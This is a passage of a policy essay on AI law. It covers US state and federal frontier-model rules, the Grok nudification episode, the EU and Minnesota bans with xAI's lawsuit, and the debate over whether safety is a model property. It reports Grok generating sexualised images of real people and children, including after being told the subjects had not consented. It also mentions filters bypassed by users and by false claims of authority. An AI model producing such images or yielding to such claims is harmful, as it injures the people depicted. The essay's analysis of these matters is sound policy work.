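New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators replaced a compute test for large developers with a revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New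 York's law still differs from California's in some ways, including a shorter deadline for incident reports and a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | $10^{25}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
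| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models above the threshold | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
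| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The penalties in the two states are small for companies of this size. A firm that barely meets the revenue test takes in $1 million in less than a day. The damage to its reputation from a public violation may well matter more than the fine.

### Washington against the states

The federal government has spent more than a year trying to preempt, or override, state laws like these, so far without success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy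 statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's original AI Act where the two conflict.

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can erase state law in this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute. Butler has much the stronger legal argument about the order, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by decree. The pressure may still work. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the original.

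Congress could settle the question, and in June 2026 two members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill to do so. It would have copied much of the state model into federal law and barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, presented the draft as raising the leading state laws to a national standard. One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

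Their next version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would override less state law while requiring more of developers. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. In exchange, federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 does not do, and the largest developers would have to give licensed outside assessors ongoing access to their records.

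The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other American proposal described here is as directly based on the belief that some harms are too large to wait for. The suspension power also addresses a problem that the Institute for Law & AI raised in a commentary on the June draft. A frontier model had recently surprised the government, which reacted with improvised, possibly unlawful powers that gave the company no due process. If officials are going to stop models in an emergency anyway, developers have reason to prefer a statute that limits how officials do it.

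Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave stronger ones standing. State laws remain in force for now, but Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her chances there. Floor preemption would deny the technology industry much of what it wanted from preemption, since companies would still face any stricter rules California added.

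### Regulating the company instead

The FRONTIER Act also shows the influence of an idea that Ball and Ramakrishnan developed for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They accept most of the case for acting before harm occurs but think a model is the wrong thing to regulate. They argue that once a company spends enough on advanced AI, the law should apply to the company and cover any risky work it does.

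Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds comes from o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. It clearly outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of them too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Such models also do better when they have more time to reason, so some of their ability depends on computing done after training, which a threshold for training compute does not count.

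Even the amount of computing used to train a model is hard to define. It could include or exclude work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and computing used to generate artificial training data. Two states could count differently and so regulate different models under the same numerical threshold, and a developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to choose the method that keeps its model below it.

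A legislature could avoid the proxy by regulating any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would reward developers for not testing for such abilities. The law would also apply only after a dangerous ability had been discovered, even though it was supposed to bring about that discovery.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither is very dangerous alone, but together they might be. Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a comparison with medicines and banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because its manufacturer's later actions don't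 usually make it riskier once it has left the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because it can turn a sound product into a dangerous one overnight.

Supervising the company would also avoid the question of when a changed model counts as new. A model-based rule requires a developer to report on each "new" model, but developers constantly adjust and combine the ones they have. A company-based rule could instead require regular reports on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies the company has found in whatever it is building.

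Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split itself into subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law for the biggest spenders won't cover them. They admit they have no very good answer to this second objection, but they suggest making society more resilient to attacks, and note that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

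Spending is a proxy too, and a clever company might reach a dangerous ability cheaply. Its main advantage over compute is that it should go out of date more slowly. American legislators have so far combined the two. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act start with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. The FRONTIER Act would add spending tests of at least $1 billion on AI development over three years for its middle tier and $10 billion for its top tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called this sort of mixture a sensible intermediate step. But it still covers only companies that cross the compute threshold, so a company that spent billions on models below it would escape altogether.

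### What the classmate gets from these laws

None of this would have done much for the student's victim, partly because of size. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, is small enough to run on a good home computer, and people have used altered versions of it to make sexual images of women and children. Its model card reports about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of at most 312 trillion operations a second. Even if every chip had run at its maximum throughout, the total would be

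$$150{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23}.$$

That is about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a six-hundredth of California's. Chips rarely sustain much more than half their maximum speed, so the true figure is probably below $10^{23}$, the level at which the Commission's guidance starts to treat an image generator as a general-purpose model. Adapting such a model for a nudify app takes far less computing than training it.

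Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would remove most of the reasons for having one. At $10^{22}$ operations, the law would cover a great many university groups and start-ups, so regulators would no longer have a short list of companies to supervise. The lower threshold still wouldn't single out the dangerous models. Training compute is a rough guide to rare and advanced abilities, but a small language model without them can write ten abusive messages to humiliate a classmate.

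These laws are also limited because they target catastrophic harm. Suppose the student used a chatbot from a large developer, well above every threshold. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fake nude falls far short of that definition. The developer could publish an excellent framework and report every critical incident on time, and its chatbot could still produce the picture. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* likewise notes that the RAISE Act targets catastrophic harm, whereas most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

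The EU's law has a somewhat wider reach. Its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole that can spread at scale, so a model producing fakes of thousands of people might qualify, but one defamatory picture would not. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed for these duties also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

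Defenders of model-based rules can fairly reply that nobody promised these rules would cover every harm. Anderljung and colleagues described frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies, excluded narrow models from their definition, and wanted more targeted laws for those. In an example close to the classmate's, they noted that altering someone's picture may be art if the person consents and harassment if she does not, and that the developer cannot tell which it will be while building the model. They argued that conduct rules and frontier rules serve different purposes. By that reasoning, it is unfair to fault SB 53 for not addressing harassment.

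That reply succeeds as a defence of frontier laws. It also means that the case for them, however strong, can't justify broad controls on models to address everyday content. Newsom's warning about false security applies here too, if voters hear that their state has passed a major AI safety law and assume it covers the harms they are most likely to face.

The two jobs can also interfere with each other. Under the June draft, states could still have regulated how companies offer AI products, but not specifically how they develop models. The Future of Privacy Forum thought that a law requiring changes to training or design before release would be hard to classify. The draft, a bill about catastrophes, might therefore have overridden a state law ordering developers to remove sexual images of children from training data. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by confining preemption to catastrophic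 risk and preserving laws that protect minors. However, it would not require the maker of an ordinary image generator to do anything about fake nudes, and no frontier law now in force does either. The EU had to add a separate ban to cover systems that make such images.

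## The case for requiring safeguards against named harms

The EU's separate ban follows a third approach. It names a concrete harm, as a conduct rule does, but it binds the company that supplies the tool, as a model-based rule does. Supporters think such safeguard duties avoid the worst weakness of each alternative. The police don't have to find every student who makes a fake nude, and the maker of a small image generator can't escape the law by staying below a compute threshold. The approach gained much political support in January 2026, after a mainstream chatbot began doing what nudify apps do.

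### Grok over the new year

Elon Musk's company xAI had built its chatbot, Grok, into its sister social network, X. In late December 2025, X gave users a quick way to edit any picture on the site with Grok. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask to see her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly, where she and her followers could find it. Some of the altered pictures were of children.

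The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help sort them. They classed about 65% as photorealistic and sexualised, which across all 4.6 million images comes to about 3 million, or 190 a minute. This is the figure most people quote, often without its source. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, gave it to Minnesota's legislators as the finding of "a study", and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) credits it to "one report".

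With a sample that large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so it could easily be off by a fifth. The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either margin. The researchers included people in underwear or swimwear, so the 3 million total includes images that aren't nudes. They also did not examine the prompts, so the total doesn't show how many images depicted a real person who had not agreed. The scale is still not in serious doubt, because the *New York Times*, counting separately, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

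xAI tightened its controls in stages. On 9 January X limited image generation through replies to Grok to paying subscribers, although anyone could still use the separate Grok app. The British government called the change insulting to victims. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users, paying or not, from having Grok edit pictures of real people on X into revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such pictures in places where they were illegal. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after these changes, it still sexualised photographs of their colleagues, even after they had told it that the colleagues did not consent.

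Regulators moved unusually fast. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok about a week later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. California's attorney general followed on 14 January, and on 26 January the European Commission began an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They all relied on laws that legislatures had passed without Grok in mind. This gives some support to Chisholm's advice to try existing law first, although Grok had already made the pictures by 14 January.

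### A service that makes the picture itself

Most law on online platforms assumes that users supply the content and the platform supplies hosting, search and recommendations, so the platform's duties concern material that someone else has made. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that this division broke down when X added Grok's image generator. A user asked for a picture, but X's own service made and published it. The article calls Grok's capability the "proximate cause" of the content, a legal term for a cause close enough to a result to carry responsibility for it.

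If that is right, deleting pictures and suspending users can't be the whole remedy, because the generator can keep making more pictures and each one adds to the moderators' work. Just Security compares the situation to product liability, under which a manufacturer may be liable for a dangerous design even when another person's act completes the injury. Blocking the feature country by country doesn't solve the problem either, because a user in a country without a block can make a fake of a British woman that can reach her friends in Britain within minutes.

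The article also plausibly explains why the regulators acted quickly. They already accepted that child abuse images are harmful and that consent matters for intimate pictures, so they only had to apply settled prohibitions to a new way of producing the material.

The point about design is convincing. Making a realistic fake nude once took skill with photo software or money to hire someone who had it, and most people with a passing urge to humiliate someone had neither. Perault's comparison to a hammer is a poor one because the service does the skilled work on request.

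Just Security goes too far, though, in concluding that regulators must govern capabilities "at the model level". X's restrictions in January were changes to the system. They limited who could use the feature and which edits it would perform, and xAI could have made them before launch without retraining anything. The article's own recommendation, to limit the prompts worldwide, is also a control on the system. Its suggestion that regulators might next turn to models that can produce "targeted disinformation at scale" is even more doubtful. The article's case depends on agreement about what counts as harmful, which exists for fake nudes but not for disinformation, so it gives much weaker support to a duty to guard against disinformation.

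### What the EU prohibited

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, formally the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added two items to the AI Act's list of banned practices. One concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Under both, a provider may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

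- generating the material is the system's intended purpose;
- generating it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A nudify app falls under the test of purpose. If it makes realistic nudes of adults, it can stay on the market only if it can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. For a general image editor, which falls under the test of outcome, no provider has been able to say since January 2026 that its use to make nudes without consent is unforeseeable. In practice, the provider of a capable editor therefore has to rely on its safeguards to stay within the law.

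Recital 12, an explanatory text that guides courts but is not binding, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and responding to complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. A provider must account for the ways users already get around the safeguards or foreseeably will. A provider that still controls the system, for instance through a website, may also have to track and report misuse.

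Under the same recital, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. A company may therefore train a network that can draw the human body accurately, and its duty begins when it supplies a system to others. The EU has in effect accepted Just Security's diagnosis but not its conclusion about models.

The requirement is harder to apply to open-weight releases. When users find a way around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases specifically. The publisher of an open-weight model can't alter copies already downloaded, so it has less to correct after release. But it still needs adequate safeguards at release. Users could switch off the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion by changing a line or two of code.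 If that change counts as a "significant technical modification", a provider could comply with a filter that stops almost nobody. If it doesn't, which seems the more natural reading, few open-weight image generators of that kind could lawfully go on the market in the EU unless their training also made nudes of real people difficult to produce.

Deployers have a narrower duty, and break the rule only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that designs posters using an image editor with weak safeguards does not break it, even if the editor once produces a nude by accident. The provider is responsible for choosing the safeguards, which is sensible because the agency usually can't inspect them.

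The ban also leaves out much unpleasant material, including cartoons, physically impossible bodies and realistic pictures that show no intimate parts. A person who merely brightens an existing nude has not "manipulated" it in the relevant sense. The exclusion of pictures that show no intimate parts matters because so many of Grok's users asked for bikinis. A bikini can expose enough to count, but an ordinary one generally doesn't, so the ban probably doesn't cover most of the swimwear pictures that legislators were responding to.

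The AI Act's highest fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission itself enforces the ban when a system is built into a very large platform, as Grok is. The ban gives victims no new right to damages, though it leaves their rights under national law intact. It is too new to have an enforcement record.

### Minnesota's stricter law

In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise learned that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account to make pornographic pictures and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. She and two of the others testified before a committee of Minnesota's House of Representatives in February 2026, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts what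 they said. One of the three was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were. According to CNBC, the man had apparently committed no crime, because he had made the pictures without distributing them.

A rule against publication would not have helped these women, so Minnesota legislators targeted the nudification technology itself. Only one legislator across both chambers voted against the ban. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as the first outright state ban on the technology, though Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), proposed making it a crime to nudify a picture of another person.

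The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* binds anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, program or other service. That person must not let users nudify pictures with the service or do it for them. Nobody may advertise such a service either. The statute defines nudifying as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person depicted.

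Minnesota's law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That makes it considerably broader than the EU's ban. The state Attorney General's Office accepts that it covers a picture altered to show a fully clothed person in a Speedo, on the grounds that he chose how to present himself and the software overrode his choice. On that reading, it also covers many of Grok's bikini pictures.

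The statute exempts a service if nudifying a picture with it requires "technical skill", defined as a substantial application of a human creator's own technological or artistic skill and judgment. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a nonpartisan summary for the state's House, describes a creator who directs and controls the output. An artist can therefore still work by hand in Photoshop, but typing a request to undress someone would not count as technical skill.

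Minnesota's statute has no exception for consent and no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions, so it doesn't really impose a duty to have safeguards, as the EU's rule does. If a service nudifies a picture, its owner has broken the law, however good its filter was. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, though a judge could set a far smaller sum for a careful company. An earlier draft would have made $500,000 the minimum, according to a summary by the Minnesota House Research Department. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual loss, and for punitive damages.

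### xAI goes to court

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech according to its content and covers far too much of it. Fortune (2026) reported its objection that "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely display in public. Ellison answered that AI policy offered plenty of worthy debates and this was not one of them. In August the federal Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported, so the case became part of Washington's campaign against state AI laws as well.

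Much depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state generally has to show that it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law need only serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues for the easier test, saying that the law regulates a feature of a tool rather than anyone's message. That argument is hard to accept, because a judge has to see which part of the body a picture shows to decide whether Grok broke the law.

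The state's practical argument is stronger. xAI suggested that Minnesota could rely on laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but those laws apply only after someone has made the picture, and they help only if somebody finds it. RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who the perpetrator is. The state also argues that the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the picture is made, even if only the user sees it. xAI disputes this, arguing that the state's interest in stopping creation differs from its interest in stopping circulation. Guistolise's testimony supports the state. She looks around restaurants wondering who has seen the pictures, and she would wonder even if nobody had.

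xAI reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children. It cites these figures as proof that it enforces its ban on nudification, while the state cites them as evidence of how much illegal material Grok can produce and how well xAI can detect it. The state adds that xAI has admitted it can switch off the relevant feature selectively, so complying with the law would be a small burden.

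Minnesota's replies are weakest on lawful pictures. xAI objected that the law stops a consenting adult from having software make a nude picture of herself, and the state answered that she can take an ordinary nude photograph. xAI also gave the example of a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, and the state suggested making it in a program such as Photoshop. The state also argued that satire is exempt because nobody would believe the picture, but a photorealistic picture of a shirtless politician is believable. The state is conceding that the law bans some harmless pictures and relying on people having another way to make them, which they sometimes don't. For example, an ordinary photograph can't show a patient how she might look after breast surgery. The EU's recital expressly allows medical simulations with consent, but Minnesota's statute doesn't mention them.

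The courts have not yet decided whether the law is constitutional. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, and xAI appealed the same day. Frank ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State".

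On 2 October the federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, granted xAI an injunction that pauses enforcement of Minnesota's law during the appeal. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had told the court about Grok's "rigorous protections" against such images. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is a setback for Minnesota but gives little indication of which argument will win. The appeal still appears to be pending. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a better case than California because California's restrictions on election deepfakes, which a court largely blocked, affected political speech. That seems right about the subject matter, but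 Minnesota's law could still fail if it covers too much.

### The British offence for purpose-built tools

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The term covers any program, service or file made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse (CSA). Offenders often make one by further training an open-weight image generator on a small set of abuse images. The resulting file is small and easy to share, and under the older law it was unclear whether possessing one was a crime unless the police also found images.

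This resembles the EU's test of intended purpose, but without its test of outcome. The maker of an ordinary image generator is not liable even if its filter is poor, because nobody made or adapted the product for abuse. That leaves less to dispute, but it would not have covered Grok. Ministers later added a way to authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether ordinary models can produce such images, since a tester who succeeds could otherwise be committing a crime.

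### The classmate under each law

The three laws give quite different answers about the company whose tool the student used.

| What the student makes | EU ban | Minnesota law, if courts uphold it | British image-generator offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude of the classmate, who is 19 and has not agreed | Provider liable unless its safeguards were adequate | Company liable whatever its safeguards | Does not apply |
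| The same picture, with her explicit consent | No violation | Company liable | Does not apply |
| A realistic bikini picture made from a clothed photograph | Usually no violation | Company probably liable | Does not apply |
| A realistic sexual image of her at 15 | Provider liable unless its safeguards were adequate | Company liable whatever its safeguards | Applies only if someone made or adapted the tool for this |
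| A fake of her stealing, or a cartoon of her as a pig | No violation | No violation | Does not apply |

If the chatbot made the nude after one plain request, the provider would almost certainly violate EU rules, because others could reproduce the result and any filter should have caught it. If the student instead spent an evening on an elaborate, unpublished trick, the provider could reasonably argue that its safeguards were adequate, as long as it fixed the gap once it learned of it. In Minnesota, the provider would be liable in both cases.

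The student doesn't violate any of these laws by using an ordinary chatbot. The AI Act excludes personal use, Minnesota's statute applies to whoever owns or controls the service, and the British offence concerns tools made for child abuse. Other laws have to cover the student's conduct. In England, for example, creating an intimate picture of an adult without consent is an offence, even if nobody publishes it. Ministers brought that offence into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode.

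The classmate herself would do best in Minnesota, where she could sue the company under the statute without proving that it had been careless. xAI's case is against the attorney general alone, so the Eighth Circuit's order may not prevent private lawsuits, but few victims would want to test that while the law's future is uncertain. (Several victims have sued xAI for damages under other laws.)

If the student used an open-weight model on a laptop, the EU would judge the provider by the safeguards it released with the model. In Minnesota, liability would depend on whether the developer still "owns or controls" the software after someone has downloaded it. The developer may well own the copyright, and the statute mentions downloads, so it could be liable for pictures it could not see or stop.

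The bottom row shows that a law naming specific harms can leave out other serious ones. A fake picture of the classmate robbing a till could lose her a job, and the same tool probably made it, but legislators didn't list it. They could add false pictures of crimes to the list, but no filter can tell a false accusation from a true one or from a scene in a film. Nudity suits a safeguard duty because it has two features that few other harms share. A filter can detect it, and a general-purpose service can refuse to make realistic nudes of real people without losing much of value.

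### Vague words, broad bans and small firms

Providers have reason to complain that "reasonable and adequate" gives them no clear target. Part of the difficulty comes from chance. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

It isn't obvious whether that filter "reliably" prevents the picture, or whether the picture is a "reproducible" outcome. A filter that stops 99.9% brings the figure down to about 10%, but a service that receives a million such requests a day would still make 1,000 pictures a day. The Act doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Recital 12 suggests that a provider need only "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, which is more lenient than "reliably prevent" in the binding text.

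Courts have long applied a standard of "reasonable" care in negligence cases, and a fixed numerical standard for safeguards would soon be out of date. Guidance and the first few decisions should narrow the uncertainty about what counts as "adequate". Many cases will also be easy. X's users had found that Grok would undress strangers in photos in response to a short public reply, and safeguards that allow this are not "adequate" on any plausible reading. Until the guidance exists, though, a cautious provider will block more than it has to, including some swimwear advertisements, paintings and medical pictures.

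Minnesota's law is clearer about what a company must achieve and therefore harsher when it fails. A company that let through 1,000 pictures could face penalties of up to $500 million even if it had stopped 99.9% of the attempts. When xAI complained about strict liability, the state answered that xAI knew what its product was doing. That may be a fair answer for xAI, but the statute applies equally to a firm that did not know. An exception for consent and a defence for reasonable safeguards would remove the strongest objections. Victims would lose little protection, since a nudify app could not honestly claim either. The EU's legislators defended their ban as proportionate partly because it includes both.

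The burden on small developers is a more awkward problem, because these laws have no size threshold. Perault objects to model-based rules because start-ups, unlike large firms, cannot afford compliance staff. That objection applies more strongly here than to the frontier laws. In the EU, a three-person company that rents a model and sells an image editor under its own name is a provider and must itself keep the safeguards adequate. If "state of the art" means whatever the richest developers can do, the standard will rise each time they improve. Recital 12 softens this by calling for measures that are reasonable for the specific system. A small firm can also often rely on the refusals and filters of the model it rents, as long as it tests them.

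Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because many nudify services are tiny. A better way to protect honest small developers is to limit the fine. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps a fine at the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, so a firm with €1 million in sales risks at most €70,000. Minnesota's maximum fine for a single picture is $500,000, regardless of who made the software.

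## Whether harm lies in the model or in how it is used

A safeguard duty assumes that a supplier's model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that refusing both is acceptable. In March 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that safety depends on context, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that neither is true for most kinds of misuse.

### The argument from missing context

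Their argument has three steps:

1. Whether a request is misuse usually depends on its context, such as who is asking and what that person will do with the answer.
2. The model doesn't have that context when it answers.
3. The model must therefore treat harmful and harmless requests alike, so it either helps some people who mean harm or refuses a great deal of legitimate work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click, as legitimate work emails do every day. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. They would rely mainly on email scanners and lists of blocked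 websites, which work whoever or whatever wrote the message.

Even a model that never wrote anything false could help spread disinformation. Someone could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story, then add misleading framing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Engineers, too, have long judged a machine's safety by where and how it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs limits on how hard it can push a frail person, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Some car-industry standards allow engineers to assess a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but McDermid and his colleagues have found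 this difficult even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a general-purpose model.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a few exceptions. AI-made child abuse material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person depicted has consented. A model can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They still thought this refusal was worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

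That correction is in a footnote, but it changes the argument a good deal because it means a model without the necessary context may still be right to refuse if the harm is serious and the lost work is not worth much.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post called "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". He agreed with a number of their points but argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

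O'Keefe can accept that misuse usually depends on context and that models often lack that context. His position conflicts with the third step, and only for some harms. For example, refusing to make nudes of real people does not sacrifice "a great deal of legitimate work". He also rejects the general rule that Narayanan and Kapoor drew from the argument, that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. But they had also said that training models to refuse was not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

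They still differ on how much the choice of model matters, but there is now better evidence. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, many of them small or old, on the same sets of prompts. On one set, DeepSeek-R1-7B produced unsafe content in response to 29.71% of the harmful prompts, and Qwen-2.5-7B in response to 0.16%. Neither model had any information about the user, so the difference must come from the models. Two other AI models graded the answers and often disagreed about what counted as harmful, but grading is unlikely to explain a more than 180-fold gap.

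This supports O'Keefe where the wording of a request reveals its purpose. It doesn't answer the phishing example, where the wording reveals nothing.

### What a system can know in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about a model that receives little more than the request. A hosted service may now also have access to a long conversation, the account's past activity, and the files and web pages that the model opens with its tools. If someone asks an agent to build a fake bank login page, write the email and send it to 500 people, the agent's context contains every part of the fraud.

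Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's tests of the model, describes a similar case. In simulated influence operations, the model helped write legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but declined to produce a coordinated posting schedule and fake account histories. These would have made the accounts look independent, and no single post would have revealed the deception.

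Access to more of the task also helps with privacy. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whether it is appropriate to send a message can depend on whether it contains a harmless update or someone else's confidential information. A model that can read both the message and the privacy policy has much of what it needs to decide whether to send it.

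A company can also check who its customers are in advance. Anthropic sells the same model under two names. The public gets Fable 5.1, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organisations can get Mythos 5.1, with some of those filters relaxed. If the same weights are acceptable for one customer and too risky for another, safety can't be a property of the weights alone. The extra context in all these cases comes from the system around the model. So the changes since 2024 weaken the claim that a model lacks context but support the advice to build defences outside it.

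Users can also lie about the context. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested three models on questions about eating disorders. When the user falsely claimed professional authority, the Qwen model complied substantially more often, while the Gemma model still mostly refused. A chatbot that ignores such claims avoids helping impostors but also lets down real clinicians.

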